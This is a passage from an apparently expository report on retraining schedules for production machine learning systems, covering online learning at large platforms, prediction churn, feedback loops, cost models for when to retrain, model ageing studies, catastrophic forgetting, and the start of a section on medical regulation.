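*A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes models at Snap that estimate how differently individual users respond to a change in the product. The models learn from completed user experiments, so Snap's training schedule depends on when those experiments finish and provide labels. Each week, the pipeline continues training the existing models on the most recently completed experiments.

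In the Google study, only 173 of the 3,000 pipelines (about 6%) continued training from earlier weights. This practice may have become more common as recommendation models have grown, but three recent examples are too few to show a trend. Companies are also more likely to write papers about systems they actively improve than about models they have left unchanged for two years. These accounts show that daily and weekly retraining is normal for important models at large platforms, but they provide little evidence of how often companies retrain less important ones.

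### What a schedule does to behaviour

Scheduled retraining changes a model's behaviour in steps. Most steps are small because successive versions are trained on much of the same data. Two LEAP models trained one night apart share 29 of their 30 days of training data, but two trained a month apart share none. Many small steps can therefore produce a model trained on entirely different examples.

The training method also affects how long corrupted data influences a model. If a fault corrupts one day's records, LEAP stops training on them after 30 days. GenPage's daily updates build on one another, so the effect of a bad day could remain in the weights, probably growing weaker, until Netflix next trains the model from scratch. To remove it sooner, engineers would have to restore a checkpoint from before the fault and repeat the later updates.

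Even when two versions are almost equally accurate, they can disagree about many individual cases. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines the churn between two models as the share of cases on which their predictions differ. For models A and B and n cases, this is

C(A, B) = (number of cases where A(x) ≠ B(x)) / n.

Suppose a spam filter sorts 90% of messages correctly and its replacement sorts 91% correctly. If the replacement corrects some of the old filter's mistakes and makes no new ones, the two disagree on 1% of messages. If the replacement's mistakes are all on messages that the old filter sorted correctly, the two disagree on 19% of messages, made up of the 10% that the old filter got wrong and the 9% that the new one gets wrong. Accuracy rises by one point in both cases, so a gate that checks only accuracy would treat them alike, even though in the second case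 many users would find familiar newsletters moved to their spam folders.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured this effect on nine chemistry data sets. They trained the same kind of model on different random samples of the same training data. Depending on the data set, two models differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but their predictions differed for 8.0% to 21.8% of the molecules.

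Churn is probably lower at a large platform than in the chemistry models. Those models had between 304 and 4,658 training examples, and any two samples shared only about 40% of their examples. Companies can also reduce churn. When Prastalo and Jablonka averaged the predictions of five models, each trained on its own random sample, disagreement fell by 40% to 54% with no loss of accuracy. Training five models takes five times as much computation as training one.

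A system can also be retrained on its own past choices. GenPage first learns by imitating homepages that users responded to well, and once it is in service, earlier versions of GenPage will have built many of those pages. Wang and colleagues warn that repeatedly training this way could make the model degenerate, which is partly why they add a second training stage that accounts for how strongly users liked or disliked each recommendation.

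A related limit is that LEAP can learn only about hardware that Meta has already used. In a test with an alternative model of similar accuracy, removing one type of hardware from the training data lowered accuracy on that type by 37 percentage points. Removing the same number of records at random lowered accuracy by less than two points. When Meta installs a new type of hardware, nightly retraining cannot help LEAP rank it reliably until some real jobs have run on it.

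## Where do models learn continuously from live data?

A system that retrains every night can take up to a day to learn from new data. Some systems cut this delay to minutes by training on data as it arrives, which is called online learning. Most published accounts of large-scale online learning come from advertising and from recommender systems for videos, music and shopping.

These fields suit online learning for several reasons. Users label the data by clicking or not clicking, and those who click on an advert usually do so within minutes of seeing it. A large platform can collect enough of these labels in a few minutes to make retraining useful. New adverts and videos appear constantly, and a model has little data on them until people have responded. This is partly why a one-day-old advertising model at Facebook was measurably worse than a one-hour-old one. A single mistake also does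 little harm, because the user scrolls past an unsuitable advert.

Other fields meet only some of these conditions. Spam changes quickly, and SpamAssassin's automatic learning is a small-scale form of online learning. But spammers can supply false labels. Fraud also changes quickly, but the right label may not arrive until weeks later, when a cardholder disputes a payment. Some makers of coding tools have also begun to train language models on live user feedback.

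### Google's advertising models

Google was using online learning to predict clicks on search adverts by 2013. The estimated probability of a click helps determine which adverts appear beside a search and what advertisers pay. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) reports that the system made many billions of predictions a day and had to update quickly as clicks arrived.

The model worked much like the simple spam filter described earlier, with features such as words in the search and the advert. It used the same update, η(y − p), adjusted slightly to keep the model small, where p is the predicted probability of a click and y is 1 for a click and 0 for none. The model had billions of weights, but a typical example involved only hundreds of them, so each update took little computation. Training also required only one pass through the data.

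The step size η matters more in online learning than it might seem. If one η applies to every weight and shrinks over time, the weight for a new advertiser's name will barely move, even though the model knows nothing about that advertiser. Google therefore gave each weight its own step size,

η_i = α / (β + √(sum of g_i²)),

where α and β are constants and g_i is the error p − y each time feature i was present. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, a brand-new weight has a step size of 0.1. A weight whose squared errors already add up to 81 has a step size of 0.01. In Google's test, this change reduced the model's ranking error, measured as 1 − AUC, by 11.2%, when the team considered 1% a large improvement.

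By 2022 Google was using a deep neural network for the same task. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with billions of weights that handles well over 100,000 requests a second. It trains on past searches once, in chronological order, and then continues with new ones as they arrive. The model makes a prediction for each new example, and the system records the error before the model trains on it. This method, called progressive validation, guarantees that the test data is newer than the training data and removes the need to set examples aside for testing.

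Google now trains thousands of advertising models a year on a shared platform. Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation*, explain that a new model first trains on many months of past data, typically using 64 to 256 specialised chips for a couple of days. After that, one to four chips are usually enough, because new data arrives only as fast as users produce it. Training then runs in cycles of, for example, an hour, and the platform saves a checkpoint at the end of each. If a machine fails, the platform repeats the cycle from the last checkpoint. It can also return to an old event when a new label for it arrives.

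### How Monolith works

ByteDance, which created TikTok, built an online learning system for recommendations and adverts. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes it in unusual detail. A Monolith model has two kinds of weights. Each user, video or advert has its own embedding, a list of numbers that holds what the model has learned about it. The other weights form a shared neural network, which combines these embeddings to make a prediction. The embeddings account for most of the model's size, which is usually several terabytes.

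Learning from one user's response takes five steps:

1. The system logs the features of each request, meaning the inputs that describe the user and the item. It logs the user's actions, such as clicks and likes, in a separate stream.
2. A program called the joiner matches actions to features, using a key unique to each request. Some actions come late, as when someone buys a product days after seeing it, so the joiner keeps older features on disk. Each match produces a labelled training example.
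3. A training server adjusts its own copy of the weights to fit the new examples. Users do not see the effect yet.
4. Every minute or so, the system copies the embeddings that have changed to the machines that serve users. These machines continue to answer requests while the new numbers arrive.
5. Once a day, when traffic is lowest, the system copies the shared network.

The joined data contains far more ignored items than clicked ones, so Monolith trains on only a sample of the ignored items. Without a correction, the model would overestimate how often users click. Suppose 1% of views lead to a click and the system keeps a tenth of the rest. The model then trains on 9.9 views without a click for every click, instead of 99, so it learns a click rate of about 9%. When serving users, the system corrects the odds to bring the estimate back to 1%.

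Copying only the changed embeddings makes minute-by-minute updates practical. Liu and colleagues give the example of 100,000 embeddings changing in a minute. Each has 1,024 numbers of four bytes, so the update is about 400 megabytes. Copying a whole four-terabyte model would transfer about ten thousand times as much data. The shared network can be updated less often because its weights change more slowly, and the researchers saw no noticeable loss from combining new embeddings with a network up to a day old.

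At larger scales, even the changes can be too much to copy. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* reports that more than 10% of the embeddings in one ByteDance system changed within ten minutes. In a 200-terabyte model, about the size of the largest the paper mentions, 10% is 20 terabytes, which would take over 26 minutes to send over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. Changes would therefore accumulate faster than the network could deliver them. The paper instead proposes training a small correction to the embeddings on the serving machines, using processors that are mostly idle.

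Monolith's design also reflects how little harm a single error does. ByteDance saves the training servers' weights only once a day, so a failed server can lose a day of learning. Liu and colleagues consider a model spread over 1,000 servers, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, so one would fail about every ten days. With 15 million daily users, each failure would lose a day's feedback from about 15,000 of them. The researchers judged this acceptable and found almost no loss of quality.

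### How much online learning helps

Liu and colleagues tested online learning in a simulation and on live traffic and got very different results. Both tests used AUC multiplied by 100, which measures how well the model ranks clicked items above others.

The simulation used seven days of public data on advert clicks. The model trained on the first five days. The researchers then divided the last two days into short periods, and the model made predictions for each period before training on it. A model that stopped learning after the fifth day had an AUC of about 79.4. The average AUC was 79.66 with updates about every five hours, 79.78 with hourly updates and 79.80 with half-hourly updates. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first few updates a day.

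In the live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online learning improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days, with an average of 16%. The relative gain in the simulation was about 0.5%. If the older model had an AUC of 70, a 16% gain would raise it to about 81. Anil and colleagues count accuracy gains above 0.1% as significant for Google's search adverts.

Much of the gap probably comes from the age of the model that online learning replaced. In the simulation, that model was never more than two days old. Liu and colleagues do not say how often the batch-trained model in the live test was refreshed, and it may have been much older. The gain was 14.4% on the first day of the week and 15.2% on the last, and it did not grow steadily. It might have done so if the batch model had been fresh at the start and then frozen. The batch model may have been retrained during the test, or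 it may already have been so stale that another week made little difference.

The traffic and the models also differed between the two tests. New users and adverts appear constantly on a live service, and a batch-trained model has no useful embeddings for them until its next training run. The live result is good evidence that online learning helped this advertising model, but a company that already retrains every hour should expect a gain closer to the one in the simulation.

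### Continuous learning in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers treat continuous training as normal for large recommender systems. *Rec-Distill* (2026) describes a general pattern in industrial recommendation and advertising, in which a model trains on stored data and then moves to a stream of new interactions. *Inherit4Rec* (2026) expresses the second phase as

C(t+1) = U(C(t); B(t+1)),

where C(t) is the checkpoint at time t, B(t+1) is the next batch of data and U is the training procedure. Each version of the model starts from the last one.

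The formula has no fixed length for each time step, so it fits a daily update as well as one every minute. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) describes a search-ranking model at Shopee, an online marketplace, that had been "under continual updates" for over six months. It trained on a daily stream for about an hour a day. This schedule is closer to Netflix's daily updates of GenPage than to Monolith's.

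Yandex Music, a streaming service, comes closer to online learning with SONA, a model that chooses songs for smart speakers. According to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), the system groups each user's plays, skips and likes into sessions over a 15-minute window, turns them into training examples and deploys new weights every ten minutes. The time from a user's action to an updated model is 45 minutes at the median and an hour at the 99th percentile, so the release interval alone overstates how fresh the model is. Some parts don't update in this loop, including the codes that represent songs and the larger "teacher" model that SONA imitates as part of learning to rank them.

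Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users, trains its model for live-stream adverts on small batches of new data and periodically copies the weights to the serving machines, according to *TAGR* (2026). *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's delay-sensitive production models train on examples within seconds, while its engineers use stored batches for experiments and to prepare new models.

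The shortest delay is on Instagram Reels, where Meta must score about a thousand candidate videos per request within a fraction of a second. It does not have time to run the whole model on each video, so it computes and stores a list of numbers for every video in advance. In *Memory Layer*, Na, Yin and colleagues (2026) cut the time a new list takes to reach the serving machines from about five minutes to about 20 seconds.

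| System | What changes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram Reels, early ranking | Stored numbers for each video | About 20 seconds from training to serving |
| ByteDance's Monolith | Embeddings | Every minute or so |
| ByteDance's Monolith | Shared network | Daily |
| Yandex Music's SONA | Most of the deployed model | Every 10 minutes |
| Google's advertising platform | Saved checkpoint | After each training cycle, for example hourly |
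| Shopee's search ranking | Ranking model | Daily |

These accounts show that online learning is well established at several of the largest platforms. They are consistent with the surveys in which 3% or 4% of practitioners reported it, because few practitioners work on such systems. The general statements in *Rec-Distill* and *Inherit4Rec* come from researchers who do, and neither paper counts how many companies train models this way.

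### Fresh inputs and fresh weights

Many systems that seem to learn within seconds have only received new inputs. Suppose a listener skips three sad songs in a row. A music service can add the skips to the listener's history, and the model may then recommend something livelier without any change to its weights. If the service instead trains the model on the skips, the weights change, and the model may recommend different songs even for the same history.

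A prediction is a function f(x; w) of an input x and weights w. Real-time features change x, while online learning changes w. An engineer can tell the two apart by running the same saved input through the model at two times. If the predictions differ, and the model doesn't choose at random, something inside it has changed.

A model's input data and its weights are often updated on separate schedules. The advertising model that Ploshkin and colleagues studied reads a user's latest actions at the time of each request. One daily job compresses the user's longer history into a few lists of numbers, and another updates the weights. The adverts shown can therefore reflect something the user did a minute ago, although the model last trained a day or two earlier. In a test with fixed weights, the model still lost part of its advantage each day, even with fresh histories.

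New inputs usually affect only the user they describe, while weight changes can affect everyone. User embeddings are an exception because they are weights that each mainly affect one user's recommendations. The weights may therefore have changed even when only one user's recommendations did.

Meta's stored numbers for each video are a borderline case. Part of the model, known as the item tower, computes them from features of the video. The storage step uses the same machinery as training. If ê is the stored list and e is the item tower's new output, a training step of size 1 gives

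ê − 1 × (ê − e) = e,

which simply replaces the old list with the new one. A video uploaded a moment ago can get its list before anyone has watched it, so the list contains no knowledge of how viewers respond. Viewers' responses do train the item tower, however, and when its weights change, the lists it computes change as well.

Faster delivery helped new videos get more views on Reels. In the old system, only 10% to 20% of videos less than 15 minutes old had a stored list, and those without one usually ranked at the bottom. With the new system, views of videos less than five minutes old more than doubled, and the share of new videos that reached 10,000 views within three days rose by 5% to 6%. Other changes also contributed, as Na and colleagues enlarged the store by half and gave the model a way to score videos missing from the store.

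### Feedback loops

An online learner can adapt to a new trend within minutes, but its own outputs influence the data it trains on. The training logs contain only items that the deployed system showed, as *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) notes, so they cannot include clicks on adverts that users never saw.

Suppose two new adverts, A and B, would each get a click 5% of the time. The system shows each one 100 times, and by chance A gets seven clicks and B gets three. A model that always picks the advert with the higher estimate will now show only A. As more data comes in, its estimate for A falls towards 5%, but its estimate for B stays at 3% because the system no longer shows B and so collects no data that could correct it.

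Progressive validation would not reveal the problem, because it compares predictions with outcomes only for adverts that users saw, and the predictions for A are now accurate. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of research on these loops, similarly says that fixed test sets can reveal a bias in the data, but that seeing how a loop amplifies it requires a live test or a simulation.

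According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), popular items can become more dominant over many rounds while little-known ones stay obscure. The paper recommends deliberately showing some items the model is uncertain about. In the example, showing B in one request out of 20 would soon correct the model's estimate for B. This would lose few clicks here, but more if B really were a bad advert.

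Periodic retraining creates the same kind of loop, as when GenPage trains on homepages that earlier versions built, but online learning makes the loop run faster. A model that trains daily responds to the results of its own choices once a day, while one that gets new weights every ten minutes can do so up to 144 times a day. Faster updates help a model correct its errors on overrated items sooner, because it shows those items, but they don't help with items it underrates and stops showing.

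Fast updates also leave less time for a validation gate to catch errors. If a logging fault records every view as a click, an online learner may pass the error on to users within minutes.

### Reconstructing a past decision

Continuous updating makes it hard to find out later why a system made a particular choice. Training the model again on the same data doesn't solve the problem. Anil and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same design and data and compared their predictions p₁ and p₂ using the relative difference

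|p₁ − p₂| / ((p₁ + p₂)/2),

averaged over many examples. If one model predicts a click rate of 9% and the other 11%, the difference is 20%. For deep models, this kind of churn could average as much as 20%. Random starting weights and small variations in the order of parallel calculations were among the causes.

The difference grows once the models are in use, because each one selects different adverts and then trains on the responses to them. As a result, an experimental model could look better than the current one, then lose that gain when Google's engineers retrained and deployed it. They reduced the difference to below 10% by replacing one mathematical function in the network with a smoother version, which also made the model slightly more accurate.

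To repeat a past decision exactly, engineers need the weights from that moment. A nightly pipeline can save every version it releases. ByteDance's Monolith can send users up to about 1,440 sets of embedding changes between daily snapshots. A recommendation made at 3 p.m. may combine embeddings from a minute earlier with a shared network from the previous night. Engineers cannot recreate that combination from the snapshots unless ByteDance also records each set of changes.

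Engineers also need the original inputs. Guo and colleagues describe how Meta recovers them without storing a user's whole history with every training example. The system saves the most recent events in full. For older events, it saves only the time range and the number of events, and later fetches the events from a shared archive. Archived events do not change, so the same time range returns the same records.

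Meta built this system to keep training accurate. If a training example included videos that a user watched after the original request, the model would learn from information it will not have when it makes real predictions. The same records could help an engineer investigate an old recommendation, but they restore only the model's input. The engineer cannot reliably reproduce the recommendation without the model's weights from that minute.

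## When is retraining worth its cost?

The platforms that learn continuously have fast-changing data, free labels and enough traffic to make small gains profitable. Many other teams have none of these advantages. For them, updating a model can cost more than it brings in, so some of the survey respondents who never retrain may have good reason not to.

### Reasons to leave a model alone

The simplest reason not to retrain a model is that its data hardly changes. A guide from Evidently AI, a company that makes monitoring software, gives the example of a model that recognises road signs. Dark or blurred photographs may confuse it, but the signs stay much the same, so newer photographs are not necessarily more useful than old ones. A model that predicts product quality in a factory can last a year, or until the factory changes its supplier of raw materials.

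Labels may also arrive too late. Evidently AI describes a sales model that becomes stale in two weeks, but new sales figures arrive only once a month. Even when labels arrive daily, retraining may not improve a model until a couple of weeks' worth have accumulated.

Computing is often the easiest cost to estimate. *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* (Majidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2024) gives a price of $370 for a ten-hour training run on a powerful rented machine. Staff time adds to this. If a new model fails validation, engineers have to find out why, even when the old one was working well. Other departments may have to approve each new version, and in some fields the law requires further steps.

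Finally, the new model may be worse. *Trimming the Risk* (2024), a paper on systems that inspect manufactured products for defects, warns that training on drifted data does not guarantee a usable model, even with correct labels. Even a model that is more accurate overall can get cases wrong that the old model got right, and people who had learned when to distrust the old model then have to relearn when to distrust the new one.

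### A simple schedule

Suppose that each retraining costs c, including computing, labels and staff time. A newly trained model loses nothing through staleness, but its daily loss then grows by a each day, so after t days it is losing at per day. Over an interval of T days, these losses add up to about aT²/2. Adding the cost of one retraining and dividing by T gives the average daily cost:

c/T + aT/2.

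A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + a/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/a).

If c = $2,000 and a = $10, the best interval is √400 = 20 days.

| Interval | Retraining, per day | Staleness, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $286 | $35 | $321 |
| 20 days | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| 30 days | $67 | $150 | $217 |
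| 91 days | $22 | $455 | $477 |

Weekly retraining costs 60% more than the best schedule, and quarterly retraining costs more than twice as much. Monthly retraining costs only 8% more, and any interval that is half or twice the best one costs 25% more. Engineers who estimate the best interval without calculating it may therefore lose little if their estimate is roughly right.

Leaving out some of the costs can make the calculated interval much too short. If the team in this example counted only a computing bill of $370, the formula would give an interval of about nine days, and the team would retrain more than twice as often as it should.

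When decay is slow, retraining may never pay. If a is five cents instead of $10, the best interval is 283 days. Suppose the company plans to replace the whole product in a year. Without retraining, the staleness losses over the remaining H days are aH²/2. Retraining once, halfway through, halves those losses, so it pays only if the saving, aH²/4, is larger than c. Here retraining would save $1,665 and cost $2,000, so the team is better off not retraining.

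### When decay is not steady

The formula assumes that each retraining brings the model fully up to date. If the newest labels are always d days old, even a newly retrained model starts with a loss of a × d per day. With a two-week delay and a = $10, the extra loss is $140 a day. It is the same for every schedule, so the best interval is still 20 days.

The formula fails badly when drift is sudden. Suppose a model loses nothing until a market change makes it lose $500 a day, and such a change comes once a year on an unpredictable date. Retraining every 20 days costs about $36,500 a year, and the change goes uncorrected for ten days on average, which costs another $5,000. A team that notices the change within two days and retrains once pays $3,000 in total.

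That comparison favors the second team because it assumes retraining works immediately. A pipeline that trains on the last 30 days of records, as Meta's LEAP does, would still be using 28 days of data from before a sudden change two days after it happened. The team might have to drop the old data, wait for more examples or write a temporary rule.

The simple schedule suggests a trigger that also works when the rate of decay varies. After 20 days at a = $10, the accumulated loss is 10 × 20²/2 = $2,000, which equals the cost of one retraining. A team could therefore retrain whenever the accumulated loss since the last training reaches c. In the market example, that would be after four days, though a team that already knew the change was permanent should retrain sooner.

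This trigger works only if labels arrive quickly, because nobody can measure the loss without them. When labels are late, Evidently AI recommends watching for drift in the inputs and predictions, which can appear before performance falls. However, drift does not show how much money the model is losing.

### How fast models decay

A team can use old records to estimate how quickly its model decays. It trains a model on data up to some past date, then tests it on each later month. Repeating this with several dates makes the estimate more reliable. *Drift Happens* (2026), which compares how different types of model age, averages the scores of models tested the same length of time after their training data ends. Without this averaging, one unusually difficult month could look like ageing.

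*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method and is the source of the often-quoted claim that "91% of AI models degrade". The researchers applied four standard types of model to 32 data sets and saw deterioration in 91% of the 128 combinations (about 116), so the figure is not a count of deployed models.

The data sets covered flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four hospital facilities, and temperature and humidity in one city. More than 80% of the combinations therefore concerned flights or shares. The 91% figure is good evidence that ageing is common in forecasts of this kind, but it cannot be generalised to all machine learning systems.

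Vela and colleagues simulated 20,000 deployments with random starting dates. Each model trained on one year of data and then made predictions dT days later. They measured ageing as

E_rel = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error and t₀ is the deployment date. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. They left out data sets with abrupt changes and models that predicted poorly from the start, so the study concerns good models in fairly calm conditions.

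The combinations behind the 91% aged in different ways. Some got worse gradually, while others kept about the same typical error but made more and more large errors. Among the rest, some models stayed accurate for several years. In one case, a neural network worked well for a year and then began to fail, while a linear model stayed accurate on the same data. The rate a in the formula therefore depends on the model as well as the data, and a team that changes the type of model should measure it again.

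A frozen model is a fixed function, so its expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and right answers changes. Vela and colleagues conclude that model ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. That is true of drift visible in a chart or a simple test, but their results are better evidence that common measures of drift miss the changes that matter to a particular model. Where labels are available, measuring the model's errors directly is safer than relying on those measures.

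Later studies also find very different rates of decay:

- *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compares a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. The gap between them widened over time.
- *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, reports that models can stay effective for more than a year after training before a gradual decline makes retraining necessary. It also describes strong evidence of decline in five models that predicted the risk of heart surgery, based on UK records from 2012 to 2019.
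- *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) found that quality fell quickly without regular retraining in practically every scenario it tested. It recommends retraining at fixed intervals, for example after every five batches of material.

The semiconductor result contrasts with Evidently AI's example of a factory model that lasts a year. Evidently AI also mentions factory models that need an update after every batch, so knowing the industry is not enough to choose a schedule.

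### Forecasts that barely need retraining

Many retailers retrain their forecasting models whenever new sales figures arrive. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested whether this helps, using daily sales of about 28,000 product-and-store combinations at Walmart and weekly sales of about 15,000 products from 46 other retailers. It compared ten types of model, each trained on all the products in a data set at once, over a one-year test period.

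For the Walmart data, retraining intervals ranged from a week to the full year. For every model except CatBoost, errors were less than 5% higher without retraining than with weekly retraining. On the other retailers' data, less frequent retraining made the forecasts slightly more accurate.

Forecasts of a range of likely sales, which shops use to decide how much spare stock to keep, were more sensitive to retraining frequency than forecasts of a single expected figure. On the Walmart data, they got steadily worse with less frequent retraining, though by no more than about 6%. Zanotti recommends retraining monthly for range forecasts and less often when a shop needs only a single figure.

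Old weights probably did so little harm partly because the inputs were fresh. Many of the models received recent sales and moving averages, so they could follow a rise in demand without retraining. Zanotti also notes that demand in both data sets was stable, without major trends or drift. In the formula, a was therefore close to zero, and the study does not show what would happen if customers suddenly changed their habits.

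Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%. For a retailer the size of Walmart, Zanotti estimates an average computing bill of about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 with none, a difference of nearly $10,000 for each extra training run. Zanotti accepts that the savings may be negligible for such a company. It could plausibly lose more than $500,000 a year if its forecasts were a few percent worse, so the case for retraining less often depends more on the accuracy results than on the savings.

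Less retraining can also make forecasts steadier. If each new version of a model gives a different forecast for the same week, a shop may keep changing its orders. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that less frequent retraining did not reduce forecast stability and may have improved it.

### Forecasting the value of a new model

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF). Unlike a fixed schedule, it takes into account how well the current model is performing, and unlike a drift detector, it also considers how much retraining costs.

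They divide time into periods and allow one retraining in each. The cost of a schedule is

C = αR + Σ pe(r(t), t),

where R is the number of retrainings, r(t) is the period in which the model used at time t was trained, and pe(r(t), t) is that model's error rate at time t. The sum runs over all periods. The constant α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If a fraud detector checks 1,000 payments per period, each mistake costs $20 and retraining costs $2,000, then α = 2,000/20,000 = 0.1.

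The future error rates are unknown, so UPF estimates them from past ones. It fits a simple regression to the error rates of earlier models, using the training date, the test date, the time between them and a measure of how much the data has changed. The regression can also forecast error rates for models that have not been trained yet. UPF then estimates a range of total costs for retraining now and another for keeping the current model. It chooses the option with the lower 95th percentile, which is close to the worst likely outcome.

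Cash App's summary for engineers, *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, says a team needs only a rough value of α and some records of how earlier models performed. In the main experiments, UPF started with a history of about seven periods. A team that has never retrained would not have such records but could create them by training models on old data.

Regol and colleagues tested UPF on five real and two artificial data sets. Averaged over a range of values of α, UPF had the lowest cost on six of them. CARA, an earlier method, did slightly better on the seventh, which involved deciding when to retrain a model of flight delays. Some of UPF's wins were tiny, such as 0.1293 against CARA's 0.1294 on a data set of fake reviews. Its largest gain was on photographs of wild animals, where its cost was 18% below the next best method's, although this test had only three trials.

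The table shows how the methods' results change with the cost of retraining, for a model that predicts whether electricity prices will rise. The ideal schedule is the one a team would choose if it knew all future error rates.

| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Cost at α = 0.9 | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Cost at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal schedule | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
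| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| Drift detector (ADWIN, 5%) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |

The drift detector retrained once on average whether retraining was cheap or expensive, because it cannot take cost into account. When retraining was expensive, UPF almost never did it. When retraining was cheap, UPF beat the other methods but still retrained less than half as often as it should have.

UPF's lead over CARA at α = 0.9 is not convincing. Neither CARA nor the ideal schedule retrained, so their costs should be equal, but they differ by 0.10. That gap is as large as UPF's lead and probably comes from differences between the test runs. The results at α = 0.1 are stronger evidence that UPF helps.

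Regol and colleagues also prove a rule for when to stop considering retraining. Let L be the most that one extra period of newer training data can change a model's error rate. Retraining cannot be worthwhile if fewer than 1 + √(α/L) periods remain. With α = 0.9 and L = 0.01, a team with ten or fewer periods left should keep its current model. Unlike the simple schedule, this rule does not require steady decay, but L may be hard to estimate.

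### Bringing back an old model

Some changes in data repeat. Electricity use in December may look more like last December's than like October's, so a year-old model may suit it better than the current one. Majidi and colleagues built SimReuse, a tool that stores old models and reuses them when changes repeat. It forecasts the distribution of the next segment of data and looks for a stored model that was trained on similar data. Swapping the models changes the live weights without any training.

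On five datasets recorded over time, SimReuse, which reuses old models, performed about as well as periodic retraining at about an eighth of the time and cost. Retraining only when drift appeared cost just 1.13 times as much as SimReuse, so most of the saving came from skipping unnecessary runs, which a good trigger can also do. Reusing old models cut the remaining cost by about 12%.

Reusing stored models depends on earlier patterns returning. It would help little against a new kind of fraud, because no stored model would have been trained on it.

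### Forgetting

Training only on the newest data is cheaper than training on everything, but it risks the catastrophic forgetting that Netflix tries to prevent in GenPage. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) explains that this forgetting happens because adjusting the weights to fit new examples destroys the combination of weights that gave the right answers to old ones.

Suppose a factory uses a model that predicts tool wear by multiplying a vibration reading and a temperature reading each by its own weight and adding the results. For product A, both readings are 1 and the true wear is 2, so weights of 1 and 1 give the right answer. The factory then introduces product B, which has a vibration of 1, a temperature of 0 and a true wear of 2. The model predicts 1, which is too low.

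Training on product B alone raises the vibration weight to 2. The temperature weight stays at 1 because B's temperature reading is 0, so that weight has no effect on the prediction. The model now predicts B's wear correctly but predicts a wear of 3 for A. Weights of 2 and 0 would have been right for both products, but training didn't produce them because it included no examples of A.

Bosch, a German engineering company, has this problem on a larger scale. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses five years of data from its factories, covering 25 product configurations, or a new one about every ten weeks on average. Earlier configurations stay in production, so a model that predicts when machines need maintenance has to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the others. The machines generate so much sensor data that storing it all and repeatedly retraining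 on it is often impractical.

Feuerriegel tested continual learning, a family of methods that add new knowledge to a model while preserving what it has already learned. These methods were combined with robust optimisation, which here means making maintenance plans that still work reasonably well if the predictions are somewhat wrong. The alternatives included further training on new data alone, online learning and a separate model for each configuration. Continual learning gave better predictions, and cost-related indicators were more than 40% lower than with the alternatives.

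The 40% figure comes from comparing methods in experiments on Bosch's data, so it is not a measured saving on the company's maintenance bill. It also does not show that continual learning beats retraining on the complete history, and retraining may still be better for a factory that can store all its data. The research centre MCML describes a separate method, ReCL, which uses the model itself instead of stored old examples and also brought large gains on data from Bosch's machines.

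Keeping even a small part of the old data can reduce the errors a retrained model makes on its old task. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) tested this by taking a model that predicts the airflow around cars, training it further on 31 examples of a new task, and measuring its errors on the old one. Mixing in 10% of the old examples, or about 33, reduced these errors by 16% to 21% compared with training on the new examples alone. Mixing in all the old examples reduced them by 36% to 42%, so a tenth of the old data gave nearly half the reduction.

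Training settings also affect how much earlier ability a model loses. In one test on a small language model, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) changed only the learning rate (the step size) and the number of examples in each step. This reduced the loss from 24.0 to 2.7 percentage points, and the model also learned the new task better. In another test, a similar change reduced the loss from 20.8 to 3.9 points but slightly weakened the new skill.

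A validation gate can miss forgetting if it tests only the newest data. At a factory like Bosch's, a model could pass on the latest product while getting worse at 24 older ones. The gate needs separate test examples for each configuration still in production, which means keeping some old data even if the training method does not need it.

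## How do medical and financial rules limit updating?

An advertising platform can replace a model as soon as the new one passes the company's own tests. A maker of medical software may need a regulator's permission first, and US supervisors advise large banks to have independent experts check their models. These reviews make each update slower and more expensive, which affects how often updating is worthwhile.

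### Locked and adaptive models

A regulator approves a product based on evidence about one version of it. Suppose a maker tests a diagnostic model on 400 patients, and the regulator judges it safe and effective from the results. If the model's weights then change, those results no longer describe the model that doctors are using. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that algorithms that keep learning could diverge from the version that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed. If each copy learns from its own hospital's patients, 200 hospitals could end up with 200 different models, each needing its own test.

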